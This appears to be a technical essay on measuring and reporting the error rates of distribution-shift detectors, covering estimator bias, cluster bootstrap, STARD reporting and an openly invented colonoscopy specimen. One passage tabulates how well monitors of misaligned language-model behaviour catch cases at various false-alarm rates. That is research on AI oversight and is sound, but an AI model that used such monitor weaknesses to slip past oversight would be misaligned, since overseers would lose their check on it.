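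The same can happen with a shift detector. Let $a$ be the alarm rate over $n$ batches in use, and suppose the team measured the TPR on $m$ shifted batches and the FPR on $r$ unshifted ones. If all batches are independent, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})\,\pi^2}{m} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})(1-\pi)^2}{r}\right].$$

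With 1,000 batches in use, 100 shifted test batches and 200 unshifted ones, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, as large as the shift frequency. The FPR accounts for 78% of the variance and the TPR for almost none. When shifts are rare, nearly every batch is unshifted and could trigger a false alarm, so a small error in the FPR matters far more than one in the TPR.

### Why weak detectors give unstable estimates

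If the TPR equals the FPR, the detector raises alarms at the same rate whether or not anything has shifted. The alarm rate then contains no information about the shift frequency, and the formula divides by zero.

When the TPR is close to the FPR, the formula magnifies small errors. If a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate changes the estimated shift frequency by 1.2 points. If a second detector has a TPR of 15% and the same FPR, the change is 10 points. Even if the user knew both rates exactly and had observed 1,000 batches, the standard error at a shift frequency of 2% would be 0.9 points for the first detector and 7 points for the second.

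The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A user can therefore tell from balanced accuracy how unstable the estimate will be, but also needs the FPR, which appears in the numerator, to calculate the estimate.

Chance can also make the estimate negative. Over 100 batches, the strong detector raises fewer than five alarms about 19% of the time, and the formula then gives a shift frequency below zero. Software usually replaces such values with zero, which makes the estimates too high on average. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) examined the 100 worst errors of this method in one experiment with classifiers. The denominator was below 0.05 in 46 of them, and an impossible value was replaced in 36.

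Some methods in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) move the classifier's threshold to make the estimate more stable. A monitoring team could likewise use one threshold for alarms and a second only for estimating the shift frequency. It would then also need to know both error rates at the second threshold.

### When the real false positive rate is higher

Biased sampling can push the FPR in use far above the rate measured on random batches. Suppose it rises from 5% to 20% while the TPR stays at 90%. The alarm rate becomes

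$$0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.98 = 21.4\%,$$

and precision falls from 26.9% to 8.4%. A user who still assumes an FPR of 5% calculates a shift frequency of $(0.214 - 0.05)/0.85 = 19\%$, when the true figure is 2%.

In general, the estimate is too high by

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,(\text{FPR}_{\text{real}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{assumed}})}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{assumed}}}.$$

The number of batches does not appear in this expression, so collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without making it less wrong.

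An FPR lower than assumed is easier to notice, at least when shifts are rare, because the estimate may stay below zero over many batches. Edwards and colleagues point out that impossible estimates can mean the error rates do not carry over from the validation data. But 19% is a possible shift frequency, and an alarm rate of 21.4% fits rare shifts with many false alarms just as well as frequent shifts with few.

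*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests comparing the estimates from different classifiers. If the error rates carry over, any usable classifier should give the same estimate apart from chance, so a clear disagreement suggests that they do not. Two thresholds on one detector can serve as two classifiers. If the scores in the example are normally distributed with equal spread, a stricter threshold with an FPR of 1% has a TPR of 73%. Bias that raises all unshifted scores enough to increase the original threshold's FPR from 5% to 20% also increases the stricter threshold's FPR from 1% to 6.4%. The stricter threshold then gives an estimate of 9% instead of 19%, which should make the user suspicious of both. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the error rates carry over, since both estimates can be wrong by the same amount.

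González and colleagues tested the correction both when its assumptions held and when they failed, by estimating the share of positive reviews in sets of product reviews. When only that share changed, by 50 percentage points, the correction reduced the average error from about 17 points to 9. In another experiment, they trained the classifier on electronics reviews and applied it to book reviews, with half of the reviews positive in both cases. The classifier's error rates were different on the book reviews, and the correction increased the average error from 10.7 points to 14.7.

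Comparisons between sites are especially vulnerable to a wrong FPR. Suppose two hospitals use the detector with a TPR of 90%, and both assume an FPR of 5%. The first hospital's FPR really is 5%, and 5% of its batches are shifted. The second hospital's real FPR is 8%, and only 3% of its batches are shifted. The formula gives an estimate of 5% shifted batches for the first hospital and 6.4% for the second, so the second appears to have more shifts when it actually has fewer.

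Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found reversals of this kind in a different setting, where one language model grades the answers of two others. Using the same error rates for both graded models saves labelling, but the grader may be better at judging one of them. In a simulation where the grader's TPR minus its FPR was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the comparison with shared rates made it more biased. On real exam questions in one subject, a corrected comparison put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

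### Estimating a model's accuracy in use

A user may care less about the shift frequency than about how often the model is right. In their 2025 risk assessment, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues calculate this with an event tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how failures in aircraft or nuclear plants unfold. The first branch separates shifted from unshifted data, and the second separates right from wrong predictions. Adding up the branches that end in a right prediction gives

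$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\pi)\,\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} + \pi\,\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}.$$

Users can get the two accuracies from labelled test data and the shift frequency by applying the Rogan–Gladen estimator to the detector's most recent results. Each new result replaces the oldest, so the estimate follows changes in the environment. Keeping fewer results makes the estimate react faster but also makes it noisier, while keeping more averages over conditions that may have passed.

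For example, suppose 2% of incoming images resembled those from Etis-Larib, on which the polyp network's accuracy was 33%. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 87% to 86%. A clinic that used the mistaken shift frequency of 19% in the event tree would get an estimate of 77%, and might withdraw a network that was working as expected.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the balanced accuracy of the best detector they tried and the share of images that the model classified correctly (or, for polyps, outlined well enough).

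| Dataset | What changes in the shifted data | Best detector's balanced accuracy | Model accuracy, familiar | Model accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | Camera location | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| NICO++ (everyday photographs) | Surroundings | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Office-31 (office objects) | Type of camera | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Office-Home (household objects) | Photograph, drawing or clip art | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.11–0.30 |
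| Polyps | Medical centre and equipment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.74 |

Across all detectors and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.90. At 0.90, the estimator's denominator is 0.80, so an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate changes the estimated shift frequency by 1.25 points. The same error changes the estimate by 4.5 points at 0.61 and by 50 points at 0.51.

To simulate deployment, the researchers built streams of batches containing between 1 and 64 images and replaced a set share of the batches with shifted ones. They simulated detectors with many combinations of TPR and TNR. The estimated shift frequency was usually within 0.1 of the true value when a detector's balanced accuracy was above about 0.75, and the errors grew as detectors became weaker.

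The event tree's estimates of model accuracy were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The researchers compared these estimates with the usual practice of reporting accuracy on familiar validation data. The event tree was no better when shifts were rare, but its errors were often ten times smaller when shifts were more frequent. A team that expects 2% of its batches to be shifted would therefore gain little from the method in normal times. The method would mainly help the team notice a large increase in that share, such as a rise to 40%.

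Larger batches made detection more reliable but did not always improve the accuracy estimates. On Office-Home, the errors tended to grow with batch size.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues published the final version in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2026. The method depends on several assumptions, which they discuss openly:

- The TPR and the FPR stay constant, so biased sampling can distort the estimates.
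- Every batch is wholly shifted or wholly unshifted. The researchers argue that shifts usually come in clusters, as in video, but acknowledge that a cloud service may receive mixed batches. Errors were much larger on mixed batches, and analysing images one at a time then worked better than almost any larger batch size.
- The model is about equally accurate on all shifted data. If a clinic measured an accuracy of 74% on one outside source and then received images like those from Etis-Larib half of the time, the event tree would give 80% instead of 60%, even with a perfect detector.

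### The expected cost per batch

With $c_{\text{FP}}$ and $c_{\text{FN}}$ again the costs of a false alarm and a missed shift, the expected cost of errors per batch at a fixed threshold is

$$c_{\text{FP}}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + c_{\text{FN}}\,\pi\,\text{FNR}.$$

The next table applies this to the three detectors that share a balanced accuracy of 0.925, again with 2% of batches shifted. It gives each detector's cost per 1,000 batches, where one false alarm costs 1.

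| Cost of a missed shift | TPR 90%, FPR 5% | TPR 100%, FPR 15% | TPR 85%, FPR 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 69 | 147 | 30 |
| 49 false alarms | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| 200 false alarms | 449 | 147 | 600 |

The detectors are equally good only if a missed shift is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because balanced accuracy gives shifted and unshifted batches equal weight even though there are 49 unshifted batches for every shifted one. A team that chooses a detector by balanced accuracy is assuming this ratio, probably without knowing it. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, recommends balanced accuracy for some problems in which both errors are equally severe. With only 2% of batches shifted, it would be a poor guide to the harm such errors do in use.

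*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that plain accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, so its hidden ratio is different. When shifts are this rare, accuracy would even rank a detector that never raises an alarm above the first detector.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends setting the cost of each type of error with experts in the application. It also notes that, for expected cost, the test data need not have the same class proportions as the data in use. A team can measure the two error rates on 100 shifted and 200 unshifted batches, then calculate the expected cost for any shift frequency it considers likely. Other people cannot do this calculation if the team publishes only balanced accuracy.

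Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues attach illustrative costs, based largely on American figures, to the polyp example. If no alarm follows, each patient costs \$635 when the network is right and \$6,735 when it is wrong. After an alarm, a doctor examines the images, and the cost is \$1,955 if the network was right and \$1,905 if it was wrong. Having a doctor examine everyone costs about \$1,925 per patient.

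The network became more expensive than the doctor once more than about 40% of the data were shifted, or about 90% if a detector was used. The 40% figure depends heavily on the kind of shift, and would be about 15% if all the shifted images were as difficult as those from Etis-Larib. Improving the detector also reduced costs more than improving the network's accuracy by the same amount.

With the same costs, an understated FPR can lead a clinic to adopt a detector that loses money. If alarms are unrelated to whether the network is right on a particular image, a false alarm adds about \$520 on average, and missing a shift like Etis-Larib adds about \$2,800. With 2% of patients shifted, the network alone costs \$1,494 per patient. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% reduces this to \$1,469. If biased sampling raises the FPR to 20%, the cost becomes \$1,545, which is more than the network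 alone costs.

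## How to measure and report a detector's error rates

Before testing a detector, a team needs to decide which changes the detector should flag and what each batch will contain when it is in use. For example, if each of a clinic's batches will come from one patient, each test batch should too. Batches that lack a class should count as unshifted if the clinic's staff do not want alarms about them. The team then divides its unshifted data into a reference sample, a set for choosing the threshold and a final test set. Each patient, camera or night should appear in only one of the three.

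### Fixing the threshold first

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on familiar data or on a separate validation shift, then keeping it for every test dataset, as a user would have to. If researchers instead choose a threshold for each dataset that makes the false positive and false negative rates equal, ODIN's rates are 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on house numbers. Both comparisons use the same familiar images, so the two false positive rates require different thresholds.

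Tuning other settings can leak information from the test data in the same way. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They tuned two of its settings on 1,000 images from each outside dataset, tested it on the rest of that dataset, and reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) kept their test shifts unseen and did not consider their results directly comparable with ODIN's.

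A threshold also needs to be set from enough data. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a study of detectors for hidden marks in images, aimed for an FPR of 1% by setting thresholds at the 99th percentile of 100 scores. On 500 fresh images, the average FPRs of five methods were between 1.7% and 3.4%. Part of this excess is predictable, because with the usual interpolation, the 99th percentile of 100 scores is almost exactly the second highest score, which a new score exceeds with an average probability of 2/101, or about 2%. The conformal rule would have used the highest score.

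*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, uses a stricter rule and sets a threshold only where at least 25 false alarms are expected in the data used to set it. This requires 2,500 unshifted cases for an FPR of 1% and 500 for 5%. The number of false alarms then has a standard deviation of about 5, so the FPR usually lands within a fifth of its target. Few clinics could collect batches from 500 separate patients, but a team with less data can still measure the actual FPR on its final test data, as *IdeaLens* did on every test set.

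The team should also state whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm, which matters when scores take few values. Suppose a detector flags 4.8% of familiar images, independently of one another, and scores each batch of 32 by the number flagged. With a threshold of five, the FPR per batch is 1.7% if a score of exactly five raises an alarm and 0.4% if it doesn't.

*ArtifactBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated music, chooses each main threshold on calibration data, allowing a false positive rate of at most 5%, and freezes it before validation and testing. It keeps tracks that a detector fails to process in the total and counts them as failures. Tests of shift detectors need the same rule, because the inputs that crash a detector, such as corrupted images, may be the most shifted.

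### Which class counts as positive

The meaning of the FPR at a TPR of 95% depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as positive, so their FPR is the share of outside images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outside inputs as positive, so their FPR is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outside ones.

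Liang and colleagues use "FPR" for the rate of missed images, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the rate of false alarms. Both papers test the same simple baseline, which flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low, and both use CIFAR-10 as familiar data. Liang and colleagues report an FPR of 34.7% on one outside dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over several. These similar figures don't replicate each other, because they measure different errors, but a reader can't tell that from the figures alone. The same error rate can also appear under different names. Liang and colleagues report an FPR of 4.3% for ODIN on Tiny ImageNet, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report the same result as an FNR of 4.3%.

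Recent papers still differ on which data counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar data as positive, while *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts outside data. Mittag and colleagues also count outside data as positive in OOD-RL-Bench, but cite Liang and colleagues among the sources for the metric.

The first version is also more useful, because a user can set its threshold from familiar data alone, while the second requires scores from the shift the detector is supposed to find. Authors can avoid the confusion by writing "false alarms on familiar inputs" and "missed shifts" next to the abbreviations. If a paper does not define its positive class, readers should leave its figure out of any comparison.

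### False alarms on random and biased batches

The FPR on random batches shows whether a detector works as its designers intended. Users also need the FPR on familiar but biased batches, which a team can make from its unshifted test data. Some should contain only one class, some should come from one site, and some should consist of consecutive frames. The threshold stays the same for all of them.

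Each kind of batch needs its own line in the results. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 5% on random batches and 64% on batches from a single night. A test with 900 random batches and 100 single-night ones would give an overall FPR of 10.9%, which is too high for random batches and too low for single-night ones. Subgroups, such as age groups or camera types, need separate lines for the same reason.

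Because the FPR on correlated frames can depend on batch size, a team should also test every batch size it expects to use and report the threshold for each.

If the team sets a new threshold based on the results, it will need new test data, because it has now used the old data to choose a threshold.

### Missed shifts by type and severity

An average FNR depends heavily on which shifts the researchers included. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues gave a simulated moon lander nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of faulty steps, one detector, which summarises the latest readings, raised false alarms at 38% of fault-free steps on average. The false alarm rate was 0% for some faults and 94.5% for another, which is about as bad as guessing.

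Severity also made a large difference. One fault enlarged every change in the lander's position and speed by a fixed percentage. When the fault enlarged changes by 15%, the best detector for it had a false alarm rate of 70% at the same detection rate. When it enlarged them by 120%, the false alarm rate was 17%. A benchmark with only the stronger fault would not have shown how poorly the detector handled the weaker one.

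A team should report the monitored model's accuracy on the same data next to each FNR. If mild blur does not affect the model, a detector that misses it does little harm. The shifted test batches should also match how data arrives in use, because correlated frames make shifts harder to detect.

### How precise an error rate is

An error rate from a few hundred trials can be well off the true one. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, the method raised a false alarm in two of 300 trials without a shift, a rate of 0.67%. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with this result. Its exact limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

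$$P(X \geq 2 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \leq 2 \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of alarms in 300 independent trials. The interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The result fits the method's theoretical limit of 1%, but a method with twice that rate could easily have produced it. The case for the limit rests on the mathematical proof, and the trials mainly check that nothing has gone badly wrong.

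In another experiment, the method raised no false alarms in 100 trials. The highest rate that would still give this result with a probability of 5% solves $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$, so the one-sided upper limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%.$$

If a detector raises no false alarms in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials with no false alarms, or about 630 trials with two false alarms.

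Intervals also show which comparisons a test can support. In the same kind of test, one older method raised two false alarms and another raised one, so 300 trials are too few to rank the three methods by FPR. When daylight faded into night, the new method missed the shift in none of 100 trials, while one of the older methods missed it in 34, with an interval of 25% to 44%. That difference is far too large to be chance. However, the trials seem to reuse a common pool of 1,000 simulated taxiing sequences, so they may show less about new evenings than their number suggests.

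### Counting independent trials

Batches from the same patient or camera are not independent trials, because whatever causes an alarm on one probably affects the others. Suppose ten patients each supply 20 unshifted batches. The detector raises an alarm on all 20 batches from one patient and on none of the rest, so the FPR is 10%. If the team treats the 200 batches as independent, it gets an interval of 6% to 15%. But it has observed one unusual patient in ten, and the exact interval for one in ten is 0.3% to 45%.

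With more patients and less extreme results, a team can calculate the interval by resampling whole patients, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw as many patients as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the batches of each patient drawn, and calculate the FPR.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

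With only ten patients, the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 30%, which is too narrow. It fails altogether if there are no false alarms, because every resample then has an FPR of zero. In that case, the team can apply the exact formula to patients. If none of ten patients caused an alarm, the upper limit on the share of patients who would cause one is 26%, and the FPR cannot be higher than that share. Treating the 200 batches as independent would have given a limit of 1.5%.

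The right unit for resampling depends on where the results should apply. If patients come from several hospitals and the detector will be used at new ones, the team should resample hospitals. With only three hospitals, resampling can't give a reliable confidence interval, so it is better to list each hospital's error rate.

Some researchers already account for dependence between measurements. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* uses one random image from each simulated taxiing sequence of about 30, because several unusual images from one sequence may be no stronger evidence than a single one. Mittag and colleagues had 334 scores after the start of the fault in each run, but resampled the 20 runs instead of the individual scores. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* gives no binomial interval for its average false positive rates, because they don't come from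 a single count of independent trials.

### Scores that rise during a run

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty run with a fault-free run from the same random seed, so that a score that merely rises over time doesn't count as a detection. The runs last up to 500 steps, and each fault starts a third of the way through.

One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers compared scores from before and after the start of the fault. Its AUROC was still 0.81 on fault-free runs with an imaginary fault at the same step. In the matched comparison it was 0.54, barely better than chance.

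OOD-RL-Bench also measures the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm, using thresholds set from fault-free data. If no alarm follows, the delay is recorded as 334 steps, the rest of the run. The detector with the best matched AUROC, 0.87, took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of fault-free data. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.84, took 49 steps. For a fault that affected the lander only when its main engine fired, the first detector's average delay was 334 steps, which means it practically never raised an alarm.

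A detection delay means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A program that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, which is shorter than the average delay of any of the eight detectors. The published files of OOD-RL-Bench include alarm rates on fault-free runs, but the paper's tables do not. The researchers calculated the FPRs in the tables at thresholds they chose separately for each fault, using the faulty scores. For a data stream, a team should report the delay and the number of false alarms per run or per day at one fixed threshold.

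### Reporting rules for medical tests

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, STARD, since 2003. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the 30 items in the current version. According to *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, the 2015 revision added requirements to state whether researchers fixed the test's cut-offs in advance and how they chose the sample size. Many items have a close counterpart for shift detectors.

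| STARD item | Counterpart for a shift detector |
|---|---|
| 3. Intended use of the test | What users will do after an alarm |
| 9. Consecutive, random or convenience series | How inputs enter a batch |
| 12a. Cut-offs, fixed in advance or exploratory | The threshold, and when and on which data the team set it |
| 15 and 16. Indeterminate and missing results | Inputs that the detector could not score |
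| 18. Sample size and how the authors chose it | Number of independent patients, cameras or nights |
| 21a. Severity of disease | Severity of each shift |
| 21b. Other diagnoses in people without the disease | Bias in the unshifted batches |
| 23. Cross tabulation of results | Counts of alarms on shifted and unshifted batches |
| 24. Estimates with their precision | FPR and FNR with confidence intervals |

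Item 21b is perhaps the most useful for this purpose. A test for one disease may also react to similar diseases, so readers need to know which other conditions the people without the target disease had. A detector tested only on random unshifted batches is like a medical test tried only on healthy people.

Cohen and colleagues warn that comparing severe cases with healthy controls can inflate a test's accuracy. Benchmarks for shift detectors can have the same fault. Liang and colleagues tested their detector, ODIN, on images of pure random noise as well as real photographs. With one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed none of the noise images but up to 8.7% of the photographs, so an average over all the datasets would understate its miss rate on photographs.

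Medical studies often state in advance the lowest accuracy that would make a test acceptable. But an evaluation cited by Cohen and colleagues found that 88% of 126 reports from 2010 had no clear hypothesis of any kind. Before seeing the results, a team with a shift detector could similarly write down the highest FPR and FNR it would accept.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the STARD guideline with 18 new or modified items. More than 240 people took part in the process that produced it. It encourages authors to describe their datasets, how they evaluated the AI test, and any concerns about bias and fairness. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* adds that the extension emphasises the origin and annotation of data and evaluation on outside data.

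These rules would improve most papers on shift detection, but they leave out some of what a user needs. Item 17 covers "any analyses" of how accuracy varies, so a paper with no such analysis can still comply. For a shift detector, the FPR on biased batches is too important to be optional. The 2015 list also has no item that mentions several images from one patient. Compliance is another problem. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, finds that papers on diagnostic AI often omit threshold selection, subgroup analysis and uncertainty.

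### One threshold or several

Researchers who prefer AUROC can object that someone has to choose any fixed threshold, and that a different choice might reverse the ranking. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) shows that this can happen. The paper tests monitors that flag misaligned behaviour by language models. Some combine a guard model, which classifies text as acceptable or not, with one or two measures of how unusual the text is. The table gives the average share of misaligned cases that three of the monitors caught.

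| Monitor | 0.5% FPR | 1% FPR | 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| All three together | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

A different monitor leads in each column. The leads at 0.5% and 1% are under two percentage points and could be due to chance, but at 2% the second monitor is ahead by six points. A paper that reported only the 1% column would not have shown this advantage.

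The objection is therefore a good reason to report several operating points rather than none, since AUROC would hide the same differences in a single average. Authors can then emphasise whichever point suits their method, so they should name the main one before the test and mark any they add afterwards as exploratory. *IdeaLens*, for example, uses an FPR of 1% for its main results and has four other standard operating points between 0.1% and 5%.

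A full curve lets readers choose their own operating point. On an ROC curve from test data, they can read off the TPR at an FPR of exactly 5%, but a threshold set in advance will rarely produce exactly 5% on new data. Authors should therefore mark the point their fixed threshold produced, or plot both error rates against the threshold. AUROC can supplement these results.

### An invented specimen

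All the details and numbers below are invented. They describe a detector that checks colonoscopy images in a group of clinics.

| | |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn staff about new equipment and faulty images |
| Not a shift | Changes in the mix of patients |
| Usual batch | 16 consecutive frames from one patient |
| Main threshold | Alarm if the score is above 2.31; set for an FPR of 5% on one batch from each of 199 patients, before the final test |
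| Stricter threshold | Alarm if the score is above 2.98; set for an FPR of 1% on the same batches, also before the final test |
| Final test | Patients who supplied no reference or threshold data |
| Failed runs | None |

The next table shows false alarms on unshifted data. Except in the first row, each patient supplies one batch. The rows overlap because the 640 patients include the older patients and those from clinic C.

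| Unshifted batches | False alarms | FPR (95% interval) | FPR, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame from a different patient | 0 of 40 | 0% (0–9%) | 0% |
| Consecutive frames, all patients | 38 of 640 | 6% (4–8%) | 1% |
| Consecutive frames without a polyp | 25 of 500 | 5% (3–7%) | 1% |
| Patients over 75 | 13 of 120 | 11% (6–18%) | 3% |
| Clinic C only | 12 of 80 | 15% (8–25%) | 5% |
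| 64 consecutive frames, with thresholds for that size | 34 of 640 | 5% (4–7%) | 1% |

The overall FPR is close to its target, but clinic C would get about three times as many false alarms as the target allows. The clinic should either get its own threshold or find out why its images differ. The polyp model's accuracy is 0.87 on unshifted data. In the last table, the detector misses most cases of mild blur, but mild blur hardly affects the model. Dark images are a more serious problem, because the detector misses 30% of them and the model is much less accurate on them.

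| Shifted batches | Missed | FNR (95% interval) | FNR, stricter threshold | AUROC | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New endoscope | 9 of 90 | 10% (5–18%) | 29% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Mild blur | 71 of 100 | 71% (61–80%) | 89% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Severe blur | 6 of 100 | 6% (2–13%) | 19% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Dark images | 30 of 100 | 30% (21–40%) | 56% | 0.93 | 0.58 |
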